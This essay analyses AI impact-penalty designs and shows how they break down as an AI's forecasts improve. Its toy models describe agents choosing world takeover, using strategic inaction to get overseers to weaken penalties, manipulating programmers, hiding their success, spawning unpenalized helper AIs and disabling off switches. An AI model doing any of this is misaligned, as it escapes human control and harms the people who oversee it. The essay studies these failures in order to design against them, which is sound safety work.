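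In the toy model, with each reading shifted by 1, the ideal predictor needs about 230 readings if σ is 10, three if σ is 1, and one if σ is 0.1. The fallback can therefore rank plans for longer than the original version can, until a single reading is enough to expose even a harmless plan.

### Adding chaos

So far, δ has been fixed. In a chaotic system, an action's effect grows exponentially, and so does the error in the forecast. If the action shifts the starting state by δ₀ and the predictor measures that state with an error of σ₀, then after time t the effect is δ₀·exp(λt) and the error is σ₀·exp(λt). The exponentials cancel in the ratio, so while both quantities are small, the total variation stays at

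2Φ(δ₀/2σ₀) − 1.

Chaos does not change the score during this period. A butterfly's wingbeat is far smaller than the errors in any measurement of the atmosphere, so its score starts close to zero and stays there, even as its effects grow into a storm. If the predictor could measure the whole atmosphere with errors smaller than the wingbeat's disturbance, the score would be close to 1 from the start.

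This can't go on forever, because the system has only a limited range of states. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, point out that after a time well beyond 1/λ, the state could be almost anywhere in that range. The forecasts with the AI on and off then both turn into the same long-run average, such as the typical January climate, and the score falls to zero. They put the horizon, the time for which forecasts stay useful, at about

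T = (1/λ)·ln(Δ/σ₀),

where Δ is the largest error that a user of the forecast can accept.

Because of the logarithm, even a large gain in precision adds little time. Take a system whose errors double every day and whose states range over a distance of 1, and an action that shifts the starting state by 0.001. If the measurement error is 0.01, the score is 0.04 for about a week and then drops to zero. If the error is 0.0001, the score is close to 1 for about 13 days, so the action now counts as having an impact. Another hundredfold improvement only extends this to 20 days.

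Numerical precision limited Vonich and Hakim's hindcasts. With 32-bit arithmetic, they fitted starting conditions over only 14 days, because longer periods needed finer adjustments than the numbers could usefully hold. With 64-bit numbers, which carry about twice as many digits, they reached 32 days before the computer ran out of memory. For real forecasts, they cite an estimate by Zhang and colleagues that starting conditions ten times as accurate as today's would extend skillful forecasts in the middle latitudes to only about 15 days.

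According to *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025), scientists conventionally accept that no meaningful prediction is possible beyond two or three times 1/λ. Over that time, the starting error grows by a factor of 7 to 20, so the limit depends as much on the precision of typical instruments as on chaos. A predictor with a million times the precision would extend this limit by about 14/λ.

The logarithm helps Armstrong's box, because if errors in the antimatter gas grew by a factor of e every minute, forecasting through an hour would take measurements accurate to about one part in 10²⁶. But this helps only because the penalty ignores everything before the two-hour mark. In the 2012 comments, Armstrong had preferred the largest difference at any moment, so that an AI couldn't seize the world and tidy up before anyone looked. Under that rule, an action that is predictable for a week gets the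 full penalty for that week, and the zeros afterwards don't reduce it.

### The hurricane dispute

In the comments on the 2012 post, Yudkowsky objected that even a sneeze, or a few transistors switching differently, would have effects that grow over time. Christiano answered that the penalty depends on the AI's beliefs, and a sneeze hardly changes the probability of a hurricane when so many other influences are unknown.

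Christiano's model treats a hurricane as the result of a million yes-or-no events, including a sneeze, where flipping any one of them flips the outcome. If even one of the other events is a fair coin toss, knowing about the sneeze leaves the chance of a hurricane at exactly 50 percent. Another commenter, wedrifid, objected that this background probability only reflects the predictor's ignorance, and that in the actual world the sneeze either causes the hurricane or doesn't.

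In the same model, if a predictor gets each of the other events wrong with independent probability ε, the sneeze changes the probability of a hurricane by about exp(−2,000,000·ε). With one error in 100,000, this is about two in a billion. With one in a million it is 0.14, and with one in ten million it is 0.82. The score therefore stays near zero through a long series of improvements in accuracy, then rises to 0.82 as the error rate falls by another factor of 100.

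Christiano thought such near-perfect knowledge outlandish for any realistic chaotic system, because many of the inputs are quantum events that nobody can predict. That seems right for weather, but Wedrifid gives a better example that doesn't involve chaos. Researchers ask an AI whether a certain program ever halts, and its "yes" proves a theorem that leads to new physics and then to a new source of energy. An AI that knew enough could foresee each step, so its one-word answer would receive a large penalty, however unpredictable the weather was. Christiano's model shows that chaos can hide small disturbances, but it doesn't cover consequences that people bring about by reasoning.

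### A real chance of staying off

The comparison also requires some probability that the AI was never switched on. The baseline forecast for an event A is

P(A | ¬X) = P(A and ¬X) / P(¬X),

which is undefined if ¬X has probability zero. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore have the switch-on signal travel through a noisy environment, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The chance can be tiny because the size of P(¬X) cancels out of the formula. In the 2013 version, a random process decides with equal odds, half an hour after the start, whether the disciple AI runs. That puts the decision in the master AI's future, so the master never has to imagine that it is itself switched off.

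Armstrong noted in 2013 that the randomness of this process also follows from the assumption about chaos. An AI that could forecast the gas would know in advance whether the signal was going to get through.

The baseline becomes distorted well before the AI is certain. Suppose the gas blocks one signal in a thousand, but the AI can measure the gas well enough to put the probability of a block at one in a trillion. Suppose also that the AI's sensors have a one in a million chance of being broken, in which case the old odds of one in a thousand apply. The probability that the signal is blocked and the sensors are broken is then one in a billion, a thousand times the probability that the signal is blocked and the sensors work. Given ¬X, the AI should be 99.9 percent sure that its sensors are broken. It would therefore compare its plans with a world where its sensors are broken, while the designers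 meant a world where only the AI is missing. The two robots that assume each other's absence have a similar problem.

A quantum event, such as a single photon meeting a half-silvered mirror, would be a safer switch than a gas because, under standard quantum theory, nobody can predict which way the photon goes. Another remedy is to ask what would happen if somebody intervened to keep the AI off, which doesn't require the event to have any probability. Armstrong and Levinstein mention this option but set it aside for simplicity. Even with a perfect switch, the designers would probably try again if the signal failed, so the baseline isn't an untouched world.

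If the AI has a real chance of staying off, the baseline forecast is possible, but KL divergence is still infinite for complete descriptions of the world, because the baseline gives probability zero to every world with a running AI. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest replacing KL divergence with a bounded measure, which would guarantee a finite number but could still give the same number for every plan. Total variation, for example, equals 1 for every plan, however poor the predictor is. Grouping worlds by readings that aren't about the AI removes this automatic difference between the forecasts, as long as each list of readings is possible both with the AI on and with it off.

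### Why coarse variables only delay saturation

Coarse readings can prevent even a perfect predictor from detecting a small effect. If the county's demand is rounded to the nearest 50 megawatts, an extra megawatt changes the rounded figure only when demand is just below a boundary, about one time in fifty. But with 200 independent variables rounded this way, the chance that at least one rounded figure changes is about 98 percent. If one does, a predictor with exact values for every variable would give the plan the maximum score. With coarser rounding, it takes more variables to make such a change likely, but larger effects are missed.

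Armstrong's own example of a coarse variable, in the 2012 comments, is the Dow Jones average of American share prices. Thousands of influences move it, so the effect of a small AI experiment should be hard to detect. But if the company running the experiment is about to sell shares to the public and will publish the results just before the sale, the AI may be able to predict one level for the average if the experiment goes ahead and another if it doesn't. Armstrong conceded that the AI would then find a large difference and output nothing.

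Armstrong's answer was to choose more chaotic variables, such as the volatility of the Dow Jones instead of its level. A good variable should be unpredictable when the AI does something small and fairly predictable when it does something large, and the collection should be likely to catch an AI that misbehaves. Armstrong called this a tall order, and the main worry was whether anyone could find enough variables to cover every way of misbehaving. The table suggests a further difficulty, which is that whether a variable meets the first two conditions also depends on σ, so a list that suits one predictor may not suit its successor.

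Using only highly unpredictable variables would be dangerous in another way. Yudkowsky asks whether an AI that counts only foreseeable effects would be allowed to release poison into the environment so long as it doesn't know who will be hurt. If the variables were the health of each named person, the AI might predict only a tiny change in each one, even if the change in total deaths would be obvious. Totals and averages are needed to catch diffuse harm, but they are also among the easiest things to forecast, because individual errors tend to cancel. As prediction improves, they may be the first variables on which harmless plans register as having an impact.

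## What an agent does when every action counts as high impact

As an AI's forecasts improve, the impact penalties on its plans tend to rise. In *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, Armstrong expected the AI to then do nothing, which he called a "great security feature". But in *Low impact*, Yudkowsky expected an AI facing the maximum penalty for every action to behave as if it had no penalty. An agent chooses by comparing its options, so a penalty that is the same for all of them doesn't affect its choice.

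Yudkowsky's first example is a penalty on the number of things an AI affects. Arbital's *Safe impact measure* calculates that a one-gram weight on Earth accelerates the Moon towards it by about 4 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared. Every movement has similarly tiny but nonzero effects on everything else, so every action would get the same count. A penalty on the difference between two forecasts can also fail to distinguish between actions, once the predictor is good enough to tell every plan's future from the baseline.

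### A choice between three plans

Both predictions can be right about the same AI. Suppose its reward u is the probability that it makes one paperclip, so the reward can't exceed 1. It has three options:

- It can do nothing, which has a reward of 0 and a penalty of 0.
- It can run a small machine in a workshop. This modest plan works 90 percent of the time, so u = 0.9.
- It can take over the world and remove every obstacle to making the paperclip, so u = 1.0.

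A limited predictor gives the modest plan a penalty of R = 0.02 and the takeover 0.95. A near-perfect predictor gives both plans R = 1. The AI picks the option with the highest value of u − μR:

| Predictor | μ | Nothing | Modest plan | Takeover | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 0.5 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.525 | Modest plan |
| Near-perfect | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Takeover |
| Limited | 2 | 0 | 0.86 | −0.9 | Modest plan |
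| Near-perfect | 2 | 0 | −1.1 | −1 | Nothing |

With the near-perfect predictor, the takeover beats the modest plan at every value of μ, because it has the same penalty and a higher reward. The agent therefore takes over if μ is below 1, as Yudkowsky predicted, and does nothing if μ is above 1, as Armstrong predicted.

The cap on the reward limits the gain from a takeover to 0.1, but when the penalties are equal, any gain is enough to make the AI prefer a takeover. Even if the modest plan worked 99.9 percent of the time, the AI with μ = 0.5 would take over to gain the remaining 0.001.

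A monitor with a veto would avoid this mistake because it compares each plan's score with a fixed threshold instead of subtracting the score from a reward. If every score is at the maximum, it blocks every plan. A monitor that only advises people offers less protection. Yudkowsky suggests that an impact measure might at least let human operators see a plan's effects in order of size, so that they could check the largest, but the order is arbitrary if all the effects have the same score.

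### Setting the weight

The example suggests a simple precaution of making μ larger than 1. Armstrong's design would easily meet this condition, because he proposed weighting the penalty so that an AI of the expected intelligence could only just act. With the limited predictor, that means a μ slightly below 45, since 45 × 0.02 = 0.9. Even a small gain in foresight would then make the AI stop.

People build an AI to get work done, so if it does nothing, they have a reason to lower μ. Armstrong warned that an AI might use "deliberate inaction" to influence people to set the penalty too low. Armstrong and Levinstein later considered starting with a very large μ and gradually reducing it until the AI does something useful, but they thought this didn't seem especially safe. The designers might take a million steps through the range where the AI does nothing, and the next step might skip the safe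 range and land in the dangerous one.

The model of county electricity demand shows how the safe range disappears. Suppose the modest plan adds 1 megawatt to demand and has penalty R, while the takeover's penalty stays at the maximum of 1. The AI prefers the modest plan to the takeover if μ(1 − R) is more than 0.1, and to doing nothing if μR is less than 0.9.

| Forecast error σ (megawatts) | Penalty for the modest plan | Values of μ that lead to the modest plan |
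|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.10 to 23 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.16 to 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.32 to 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | none |

The range disappears when the modest plan's penalty reaches 0.9, so the scheme can fail even if the penalties aren't exactly equal. With a penalty of 0.9 or more, the AI will do nothing as designers gradually lower μ, until μ reaches 1 and it takes over.

If μ stays fixed while the forecasts improve, the change is just as abrupt. With μ = 2, the AI carries out the modest plan until σ falls to about 0.84 megawatts, then stops working. With μ = 0.5, it continues until σ is about 0.39 megawatts, then switches to the takeover.

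Armstrong and Levinstein also give a less mathematical reason to expect no safe range. If people can see that the AI has done something, they may report and discuss it, which could affect economic policy, philosophy and AI development. An AI that can predict these effects may find that every useful action has a large impact.

With KL divergence, which has no maximum, better foresight has the same effect in the toy model as raising μ. It can make the AI stop working, but it can't make a takeover more attractive than the modest plan.

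But an unbounded penalty can dominate an AI's decisions even when it is very unlikely. Yudkowsky recalls a penalty written on a whiteboard as a fraction whose denominator could get very close to zero in some imaginable universes. An AI with this penalty would have spent all its effort on making tiny probabilities of vast penalties even smaller. For example, a one in a trillion chance of a penalty of 10¹⁵ adds 1,000 to the expected penalty, which far outweighs a reward capped at 1. To avoid this, the probability of a penalty has to shrink at least as fast as its size grows.

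### Whether doing nothing is free

Armstrong's prediction also requires the null action to keep a low penalty, which depends on the baseline. In Armstrong's design with a master AI and a disciple AI, the master can take the null action by writing an empty program. The disciple then stays off whether or not the random process would have let it run, so the penalty is zero no matter how good the predictor is.

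Armstrong and Levinstein's joint paper instead uses a baseline in which the AI was never successfully switched on. An idle AI still draws power and warms the room, and its owners may behave differently because they know it is running. Armstrong and Levinstein would keep the AI in a sealed box so that people can't see whether it is active. A near-perfect predictor might still foresee a difference between an idle AI and one that was never switched on, in which case the null action would also have the maximum penalty. The three options would then be worth −μ, 0.9 − μ and 1 − μ, so the AI would choose the takeover at every value of μ.

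This problem also develops gradually. If an idle AI has a penalty of 0.9, doing nothing beats a takeover only if μ is above 10. If the penalty is 0.99, μ has to be above 100.

One remedy, used in Yudkowsky's *Low impact*, is to compare each plan with a world where the AI is on but takes the null action. Doing nothing then has no penalty by definition, but it may not be harmless if the AI is halfway through a job. Suppose the AI is painting cars with tiny self-replicating machines when its forecasts improve and the penalty for every further action becomes too high. The machines will keep replicating if it stops.

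Yudkowsky suggests having the AI make "abortable plans", which it can cancel partway through with little overall impact. For example, each machine could contain a quiet self-destruct switch. But using the switch is also an action, and if it gets the maximum penalty and no reward, the AI will prefer to leave the machines running. The designers would then have to exempt the switch from the penalty or let people operate it.

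Moral philosophers have found a similar problem with acting at all. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, consider a drive to the supermarket. It slightly delays other drivers, which can change when they conceive children and therefore who is born, and those people and their descendants will cause some fatal accidents and prevent others. Many philosophers hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, and that an equal benefit to someone else doesn't make up for it. It seems to follow that everyone should do as little as possible, which MacAskill and Mogensen consider absurd. One reply is that the unforeseeable benefits and harms are equal in expectation, so the drive leaves nobody worse off in advance. They answer with an ambulance programmed to run over a pedestrian whenever this would save more patients on board. Using it might improve everyone's chances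 in advance, but they think it would still be wrong. D’Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, favours a version of the reply in which the rule against doing harm loses its extra force only if an action raises nobody's risk in advance. This reply fails if the driver knows that the trip will lead to a particular person's death, because the trip then raises that person's risk and the rule applies in full. A commenter on *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism* noticed that this kind of reasoning could lead people to avoid finding out who will be harmed.

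### Steering the world and holding it still

A powerful enough AI has more than three options, and some of the others could be worse than doing nothing despite having a low penalty. Yudkowsky gives examples of an AI told to cure cancer or paint cars pink with as little impact as possible.

In a chaotic system, every action can count as high impact. If anything the AI does will eventually rearrange all the air in the atmosphere, an impact penalty gives it no reason to avoid rearranging the air to suit itself, perhaps by causing a hurricane or destroying a target with lightning. Penalizing the AI only for foreseeable effects would help while its foresight is limited, because it can foresee a lightning strike that it plans but not the storms that its ordinary work causes by accident. A near-perfect predictor could foresee both, so both would receive the maximum penalty.

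Yudkowsky also describes stasis incentives, which are reasons for an AI to hold the world to its baseline. After curing cancer, the AI might kill enough people to keep the death rate where it would have been. It might alter its programmers' minds so that they do what they would have done if it had stayed idle. It might spread across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies close to its expected state.

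Suppose the AI in the earlier example can also take over, make its paperclip with certainty and use its power to keep nearly every measured variable at its baseline value, for a penalty of only 0.05. This plan is worth 0.975 when μ = 0.5 and 0.9 when μ = 2, and beats all three original options in both cases. It beats the null action for any μ below 20. A large μ would make the AI do nothing if it had only the original options, but with this plan available, it gives the AI a strong reason to control the world.

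Better prediction can make this plan easier. A limited predictor's baseline forecast is spread over many possible futures, and if the AI forced the world into one of them, the forecast would become much narrower. In the toy model, narrowing the forecast to a tenth of its width gives a total variation of 0.80, even if the centre doesn't move. The AI would have to imitate the baseline's randomness to avoid this penalty. With a near-perfect predictor, the baseline is already close to a single future, so it gives the AI specific values to maintain.

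Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that an extremely powerful AI could set their variables to any values it liked. They hope the penalty will take effect before the AI starts making sweeping changes. That might work if gaining that much power always disturbs some of the variables. The more precisely the AI can forecast those disturbances, the better it can plan around them.

The same incentive can appear on a smaller scale. A reader of Armstrong's post about the paperclip in the exploding box suggested that the AI would try to stop people from learning that it had succeeded, because the news might encourage more AI research. It might destroy sensors, or wait until the last few seconds to make the paperclip. Armstrong replied that nobody observes the AI in this example, and left the problem of getting useful work out of the AI for later. Another reader pointed out that a penalty weak enough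 to allow the paperclip might also allow a cover-up, while one strong enough to prevent the cover-up might rule out the paperclip.

If the AI plans across several tasks, it can also act early to reduce later penalties. Yudkowsky imagines it secretly setting up a system to control the weather while it paints cars. The system stops later tasks from disturbing the weather further, though it doesn't undo the disturbance from the first task. The AI might also steer its programmers towards giving it tasks with less impact.

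Another way to lower the penalty is to change what would happen without the AI. Suppose two AIs have the same task and each will do all the work if the other fails. If either did nothing, the result would be almost the same, so each one's impact counts as close to zero, even though together they may have a very large impact. An AI could build such a backup during one task to reduce its penalty in the next.

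Penalising it in advance for the backup's later effects would discourage this, but Yudkowsky points out that the AI would then be minimising its impact across tasks, which gives it a reason to control the weather. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist. They say this patches one problem but doesn't guarantee that there are no others.

### Passing tests and failing later

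In the three-plan example, tests with the limited predictor would show no difference between μ = 0.5 and μ = 2, because both AIs choose the modest plan. After both get the same improvement in forecasting, one takes over and the other does nothing. Their goals, penalty formulas and options haven't changed, and neither has tried to deceive anyone.

The same could happen to Yudkowsky's AI, which outgrows the crude world model it had in training. Tests could also miss the whiteboard penalty's flaw, because an AI might not think of very unlikely scenarios with vast penalties until it became much more capable.

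Arbital's *Context disaster* discusses the more general hope that engineers can test an AI in a restricted setting and release it only if it behaves well. It compares this to drawing samples from one barrel to learn about another. The samples support statistical guarantees about later draws from the same barrel, but not about a different one. Distrusting a test still requires a specific reason to think the barrels differ, since people reasonably expect electrons to have the same mass next year without such a guarantee. A penalty that changes with the quality of the AI's forecasts is such a reason.

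Engineers can partly make up for this by checking the calculation as well as the behaviour. They could set the penalty to its maximum for every plan except the null action, then see what the AI would choose. With μ = 0.5, this would reveal the takeover immediately, as long as the AI had thought of it.

Another check doesn't require a list of plans. If the null action has no penalty, and μ times the maximum penalty is greater than the maximum reward, no plan with the maximum penalty can beat doing nothing, even a plan nobody has thought of yet. The check doesn't rule out a plan to control the world that keeps its penalty low, and it no longer applies if someone lowers μ because the AI has stopped working.

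## Impact measured by distance moved or options lost

A penalty based on total variation saturates because it measures how easily a predictor can tell two futures apart. An impact measure can instead penalize an action for how far apart the futures are, or for the options it opens or closes. Certainty alone doesn't push these scores to their maximum, but chaos and the AI's competence can still make them useless.

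### Distance between outcomes

The earth-mover distance (or Wasserstein distance) between two forecasts is the least work needed to turn one into the other, if each is pictured as a heap of earth that is highest over the most likely outcomes. Moving the whole heap by one unit of distance counts as 1.

In the toy model, the heaps have the same shape, so sliding one along by δ turns it into the other. No method can move the material less on average, because the heap's average position has to shift by δ. The distance is therefore δ, whatever σ is. For the county's electricity demand, the harmless plan scores 1 and the secret factory scores 100, whether the forecast error is 100 megawatts or 0.1. Designers could choose the penalty's weight once and keep it as the forecasts improved.

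In *Low impact*, Yudkowsky considers penalties such as the expected movement of every atom compared with the null action. The definition would have to keep working when the AI's model of physics changed. If an AI switched from modelling the world as atoms to modelling it as quarks, it might conclude that no atoms had moved, and every plan would have a penalty of zero.

Longer foresight can also distort the measure of impact. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that realises its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact is measured by mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth is trivial by comparison. An AI that looked only a century ahead would not count the change in orbits. Fixing this requires choosing which variables matter, which is a separate problem.

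### Comparing forecasts and comparing worlds

In a chaotic system, the score depends on the order of the calculation, as Armstrong's hurricane example showed. Suppose the storm is equally likely to hit any point on a straight coast 900 kilometres long, and any ordinary act by the AI completely randomizes where it lands.

A separate comparison makes one forecast for the AI acting and another for the null action, then measures the distance between the two forecasts. Both spread the storm evenly along the coast, so the distance is zero. A paired comparison measures the distance between the two landing points in each possible world, then averages those distances. Two random points on this coast are 300 kilometres apart on average, so the ordinary act scores 300, even though nobody can predict where the storm will land.

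Now suppose the AI deliberately steers the storm into a city halfway along the coast. The storm would otherwise have landed an average of 225 kilometres from the city, and both methods give that distance as the score.

| Average score (kilometres) | Ordinary act | Strike on the city |
|---|---|---|
| Separate comparison, limited predictor | 0 | 225 |
| Separate comparison, near-perfect predictor | 300 | 225 |
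| Paired comparison, any predictor | 300 | 225 |

The separate comparison works only while the predictor is limited. A near-perfect predictor narrows each forecast to a single point, so the distance between the forecasts becomes the distance between the two real landing points, as in the paired comparison. The deliberate strike then scores lower than an accident. (A strike on a city at the end of the coast would still score higher, at 450.) The paired comparison gives this wrong ranking however good the predictor is. It also gives nearly every act a high score, since nearly every act disturbs the weather.

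The separate score changes gradually from one row of the table to the next. In the earlier example of a chaotic system, errors double every day and the action shifts the starting state by 0.001, on a scale where the whole range is 1. The gap between the two forecasts also doubles every day, until both have spread over that range. If the starting measurements have an error of 0.01, the gap reaches only about a tenth of the range before that happens, but with an error of 0.001 it can reach the whole range. So every gain in precision raises the highest score a small disturbance can get, until that score matches the score of a deliberate change.

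Some published formulas don't specify how to pair the AI's world with the baseline world. Naiff and Goel write a version of Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty as the expected value of the largest gap between the two worlds across all measured variables. That expectation depends on how the program pairs the worlds. If it draws them independently, even an idle AI gets a penalty. With a forecast error of 10 megawatts, the penalty is 11.28 for doing nothing and 11.31 for using an extra megawatt. Better prediction would help this version, at least where there is no chaos. With an error of 0.1 megawatts, the penalties are 0.11 and 1.00.

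Averaging over time can also hide chaotic effects. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a test of side effects based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to fixed rules and small changes can spread a long way. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) explains that SafeLife scores side effects from the average state of the grid over a series of steps after the agent has finished. This method doesn't rely on the evaluator's ignorance, because a perfect predictor would calculate the same average as anyone else. In the real world, a time average would be unaffected by a storm that came on a different day, but it could also miss an attack that left few lasting traces.

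### Relative reachability

Ordinary distances are symmetric, so going from an intact vase to a broken one counts as the same distance as going back. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves that this symmetry can mislead an AI that plans with a learned model of the world. If the planner uses a symmetric estimate of the time to its goal, an irreversible outcome adds a penalty of at most three planning horizons, however long the task lasts. The planner may then choose a quick route that risks the outcome over a slower, safe one. A directed distance, which can be longer in one direction than the other, takes into account the time needed to get back. If there is no way back, the penalty is the length of the whole episode.

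Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, built an impact penalty from the difficulty of getting to other states. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, γ is a discount factor, and the maximum is over everything the agent could do. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90. A state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0.

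One simple penalty measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues showed a flaw in it using a gridworld, a grid where an agent moves one square at a time. A box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest path pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays stuck. A slightly longer path pushes the box to the right, and the agent can push it back later. But the agent then ends up on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact baseline in either case. Both paths get the maximum penalty, so the agent takes the shorter one.

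Relative reachability instead counts how many states have become harder to reach. If the agent is in state x and the baseline is b, the penalty is

d(x; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0),

where the sum runs over all states s, and |S| is the number of states. A box in the corner rules out every state in which the box is somewhere else, so that path now has the larger penalty. The agent learned to push the box to the right.

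The baseline against which impact was measured mattered as much as the formula. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline, the agent took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt to stop a diner from eating it. When they used a world where the agent had never acted, the agent rescued a vase from the end of a belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. A "stepwise" baseline, which compares the consequences of each action with those of doing nothing at that moment, eliminated both problems.

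The agent could compare these consequences because it had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. Relative reachability worked with this perfect foresight, but the test world had few states, and the agent could return to most of them. In the physical world, molecules never return to exactly the same arrangement. Krakovna and colleagues didn't test a world like this, but their formula implies what would happen.

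If the agent's model records only the position of the box, the penalty works as intended. If it also records every air molecule, then after any movement the agent can no longer reach any of the exact states it could have reached by waiting. Pushing the box to the right, pushing it into the corner and burning down the building therefore all get the same maximum penalty, even though dividing by the number of conceivable states makes it a tiny number. If quantum chance decides where the molecules go, the agent can't reliably reach any chosen arrangement even by waiting, so the scores all fall towards zero and again fail to distinguish between plans.

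Grouping states by things people care about, such as whether the vase is intact, would restore the distinction. But a more capable agent could then get a lower penalty for breaking the vase. If the agent can't mend or replace it, the reachability of states with an intact vase falls to 0. If the agent knows how to make an identical vase in ten steps, reachability falls only from 1 to 0.90, and if γ is 1 it doesn't fall at all. The low penalty correctly reflects that the damage is reversible, but the agent gets it even if it never makes a new vase. The penalty for killing someone would stay high as long as the agent couldn't bring people back to life.

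### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the agent's ability to achieve goals instead of its ability to reach states. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its real task. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Writing ∅ for the null action, the penalty is

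Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

In this method, called attainable utility preservation, the agent maximises the reward for its task minus λ times this penalty. The auxiliary goals can be random, because breaking equipment or getting stuck makes most goals harder to achieve, including whatever goal the designers should have specified. In a gridworld like the one with the box, five random goals were enough to protect the box.

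Unlike relative reachability in its usual form, this penalty counts gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues show why this matters with a gridworld in which the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables an off switch. It can't reach its goal without disabling the switch, but they want it to accept the shutdown. The relative reachability agent disabled the switch, because staying on doesn't make any state harder to reach.

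Attainable utility preservation also failed here when the agent had no model for looking ahead, but it worked better with more foresight. Suppose one auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step that the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996 per step. This goal is worth 250 if the agent disables the switch now and 249 if it waits one step and then disables it, so disabling it now appears to change almost nothing. A second version of the agent had a perfect model and compared disabling the switch with leaving it alone, assuming that it did nothing more for several steps afterward. It would still be running in the first case and shut down in the second, so the penalty for disabling the switch was large and the agent left it alone.

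But the same arithmetic suggests a problem with very capable agents, which the experiments didn't cover. Suppose an AI could seize a power station in two steps whenever it liked. If it does nothing for nine steps, it can still seize the station afterwards. Seizing it now makes its goals achievable only two steps sooner, which changes their value by about 0.8 percent. A less capable AI with a single chance to seize the station would get a much larger penalty. As an AI learns more ways to get what it wants, each gain or loss makes less difference to what it can attain, and the penalty vanishes.

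Random goals have a further weakness if they depend on the exact state of the world. As in the gridworlds, let each state have a random reward between 0 and 1. Suppose that the agent can predict well enough to steer the world into any of n states, and that it stays in the best one. The best reward is n/(n + 1) on average. If an action merely rearranges the air, the agent gets a fresh set of n states, and the best reward changes by an average of

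2n / ((2n + 1)(n + 1)),

or about 0.001 when n is 1,000. An action that increases the number of states from a thousand to a million also changes it by about 0.001, because the best of a thousand was already close to 1. A footstep and a thousandfold gain in power would have the same penalty. A large loss of power would still stand out, since dropping to ten states changes the best reward by 0.09. Goals such as staying switched on don't have this weakness, because they don't depend on where the molecules are.

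An AI might also gain power without increasing its own options. Naiff and Goel point out that both measures cover only what the agent itself can do. An agent penalized for becoming more powerful could build a second AI that has no such penalty, as long as the first agent doesn't control the second AI when it starts to act.

### Impact on what people expect

Turner later gave a more general account in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), posted on the forum LessWrong under the name TurnTrout. It argues that something has an impact on a person when it changes how well they expect to be able to get what they want. Jumbling stars that nobody can ever reach would change the universe enormously but be no big deal to anyone. A bonus of 20,000 dollars is a big deal, and equally so to someone who has never heard of atoms. So judging this kind of impact, unlike measuring the movement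 of atoms, doesn't require the right physics.

If impact is a change in expectations over time, a perfect predictor would never register any. Someone who learns on Monday that a bonus will arrive on Friday feels the impact on Monday, and none when the money comes. A monitor might raise an alarm whenever its estimate of people's prospects falls. If an AI's plan will cut those prospects from 100 to 40, a limited monitor estimates 100 until the plan takes effect, then registers a loss of 60. A perfect monitor predicts the plan from the start, so its estimate is always 40 and it never raises the alarm.

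Comparing actions avoids this problem. The perfect monitor can still work out that people's prospects would be 100 under the null action and 40 under the plan, a difference of 60. Attainable utility preservation makes this kind of comparison, but for the AI's prospects instead of people's. Any measure based on expectations should therefore specify whether it compares two times or two actions.

### From gridworlds to AI agents

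The early experiments used very small worlds, partly because relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states. Krakovna and colleagues said the exact form wasn't tractable for anything more complex than a gridworld. *SafeLife 1.0* similarly said both measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) then tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife. It replaced the set of random goals with a single goal that a neural network derived from random exploration, and the agent still avoided many side effects. But this agent learned by trial and error, without a model that could forecast how changes would spread. The gridworld agents had perfect models, but their worlds weren't chaotic. So neither experiment shows how the method would work for an AI that can foresee chaotic effects.

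Later work kept parts of these designs. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline but penalises only changes for the worse. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the comparison with a cautious default action but replaces the values of auxiliary goals with scores from smaller language models. Its system raises the penalty's weight after each violation it observes and lowers it otherwise. In a text adventure game, the system cut ethical violations from 21.5 percent to 12.7 percent of actions without reducing the reward. Overman and Bayati note that if a harmful action and the default have nearly the same score, the system needs a very large weight to prevent the harm. A penalty that vanishes as the AI becomes more capable would cause this problem.

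For AI agents that use software tools, researchers have turned to simpler measures of reversibility. *POLAR* (2026) looks for a sequence of calls that would undo what an agent is about to do. A call scores high if it has a direct inverse, lower if the agent can only partly compensate for it, and zero if it has an external side effect. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which cites relative reachability as a precedent, has developers declare in advance how reversible each kind of call is. These declarations don't change when a predictor improves, because they describe the kind of action rather than its consequences. For the same reason, they can't indicate when an easily undone edit will cause serious harm before anyone undoes it.

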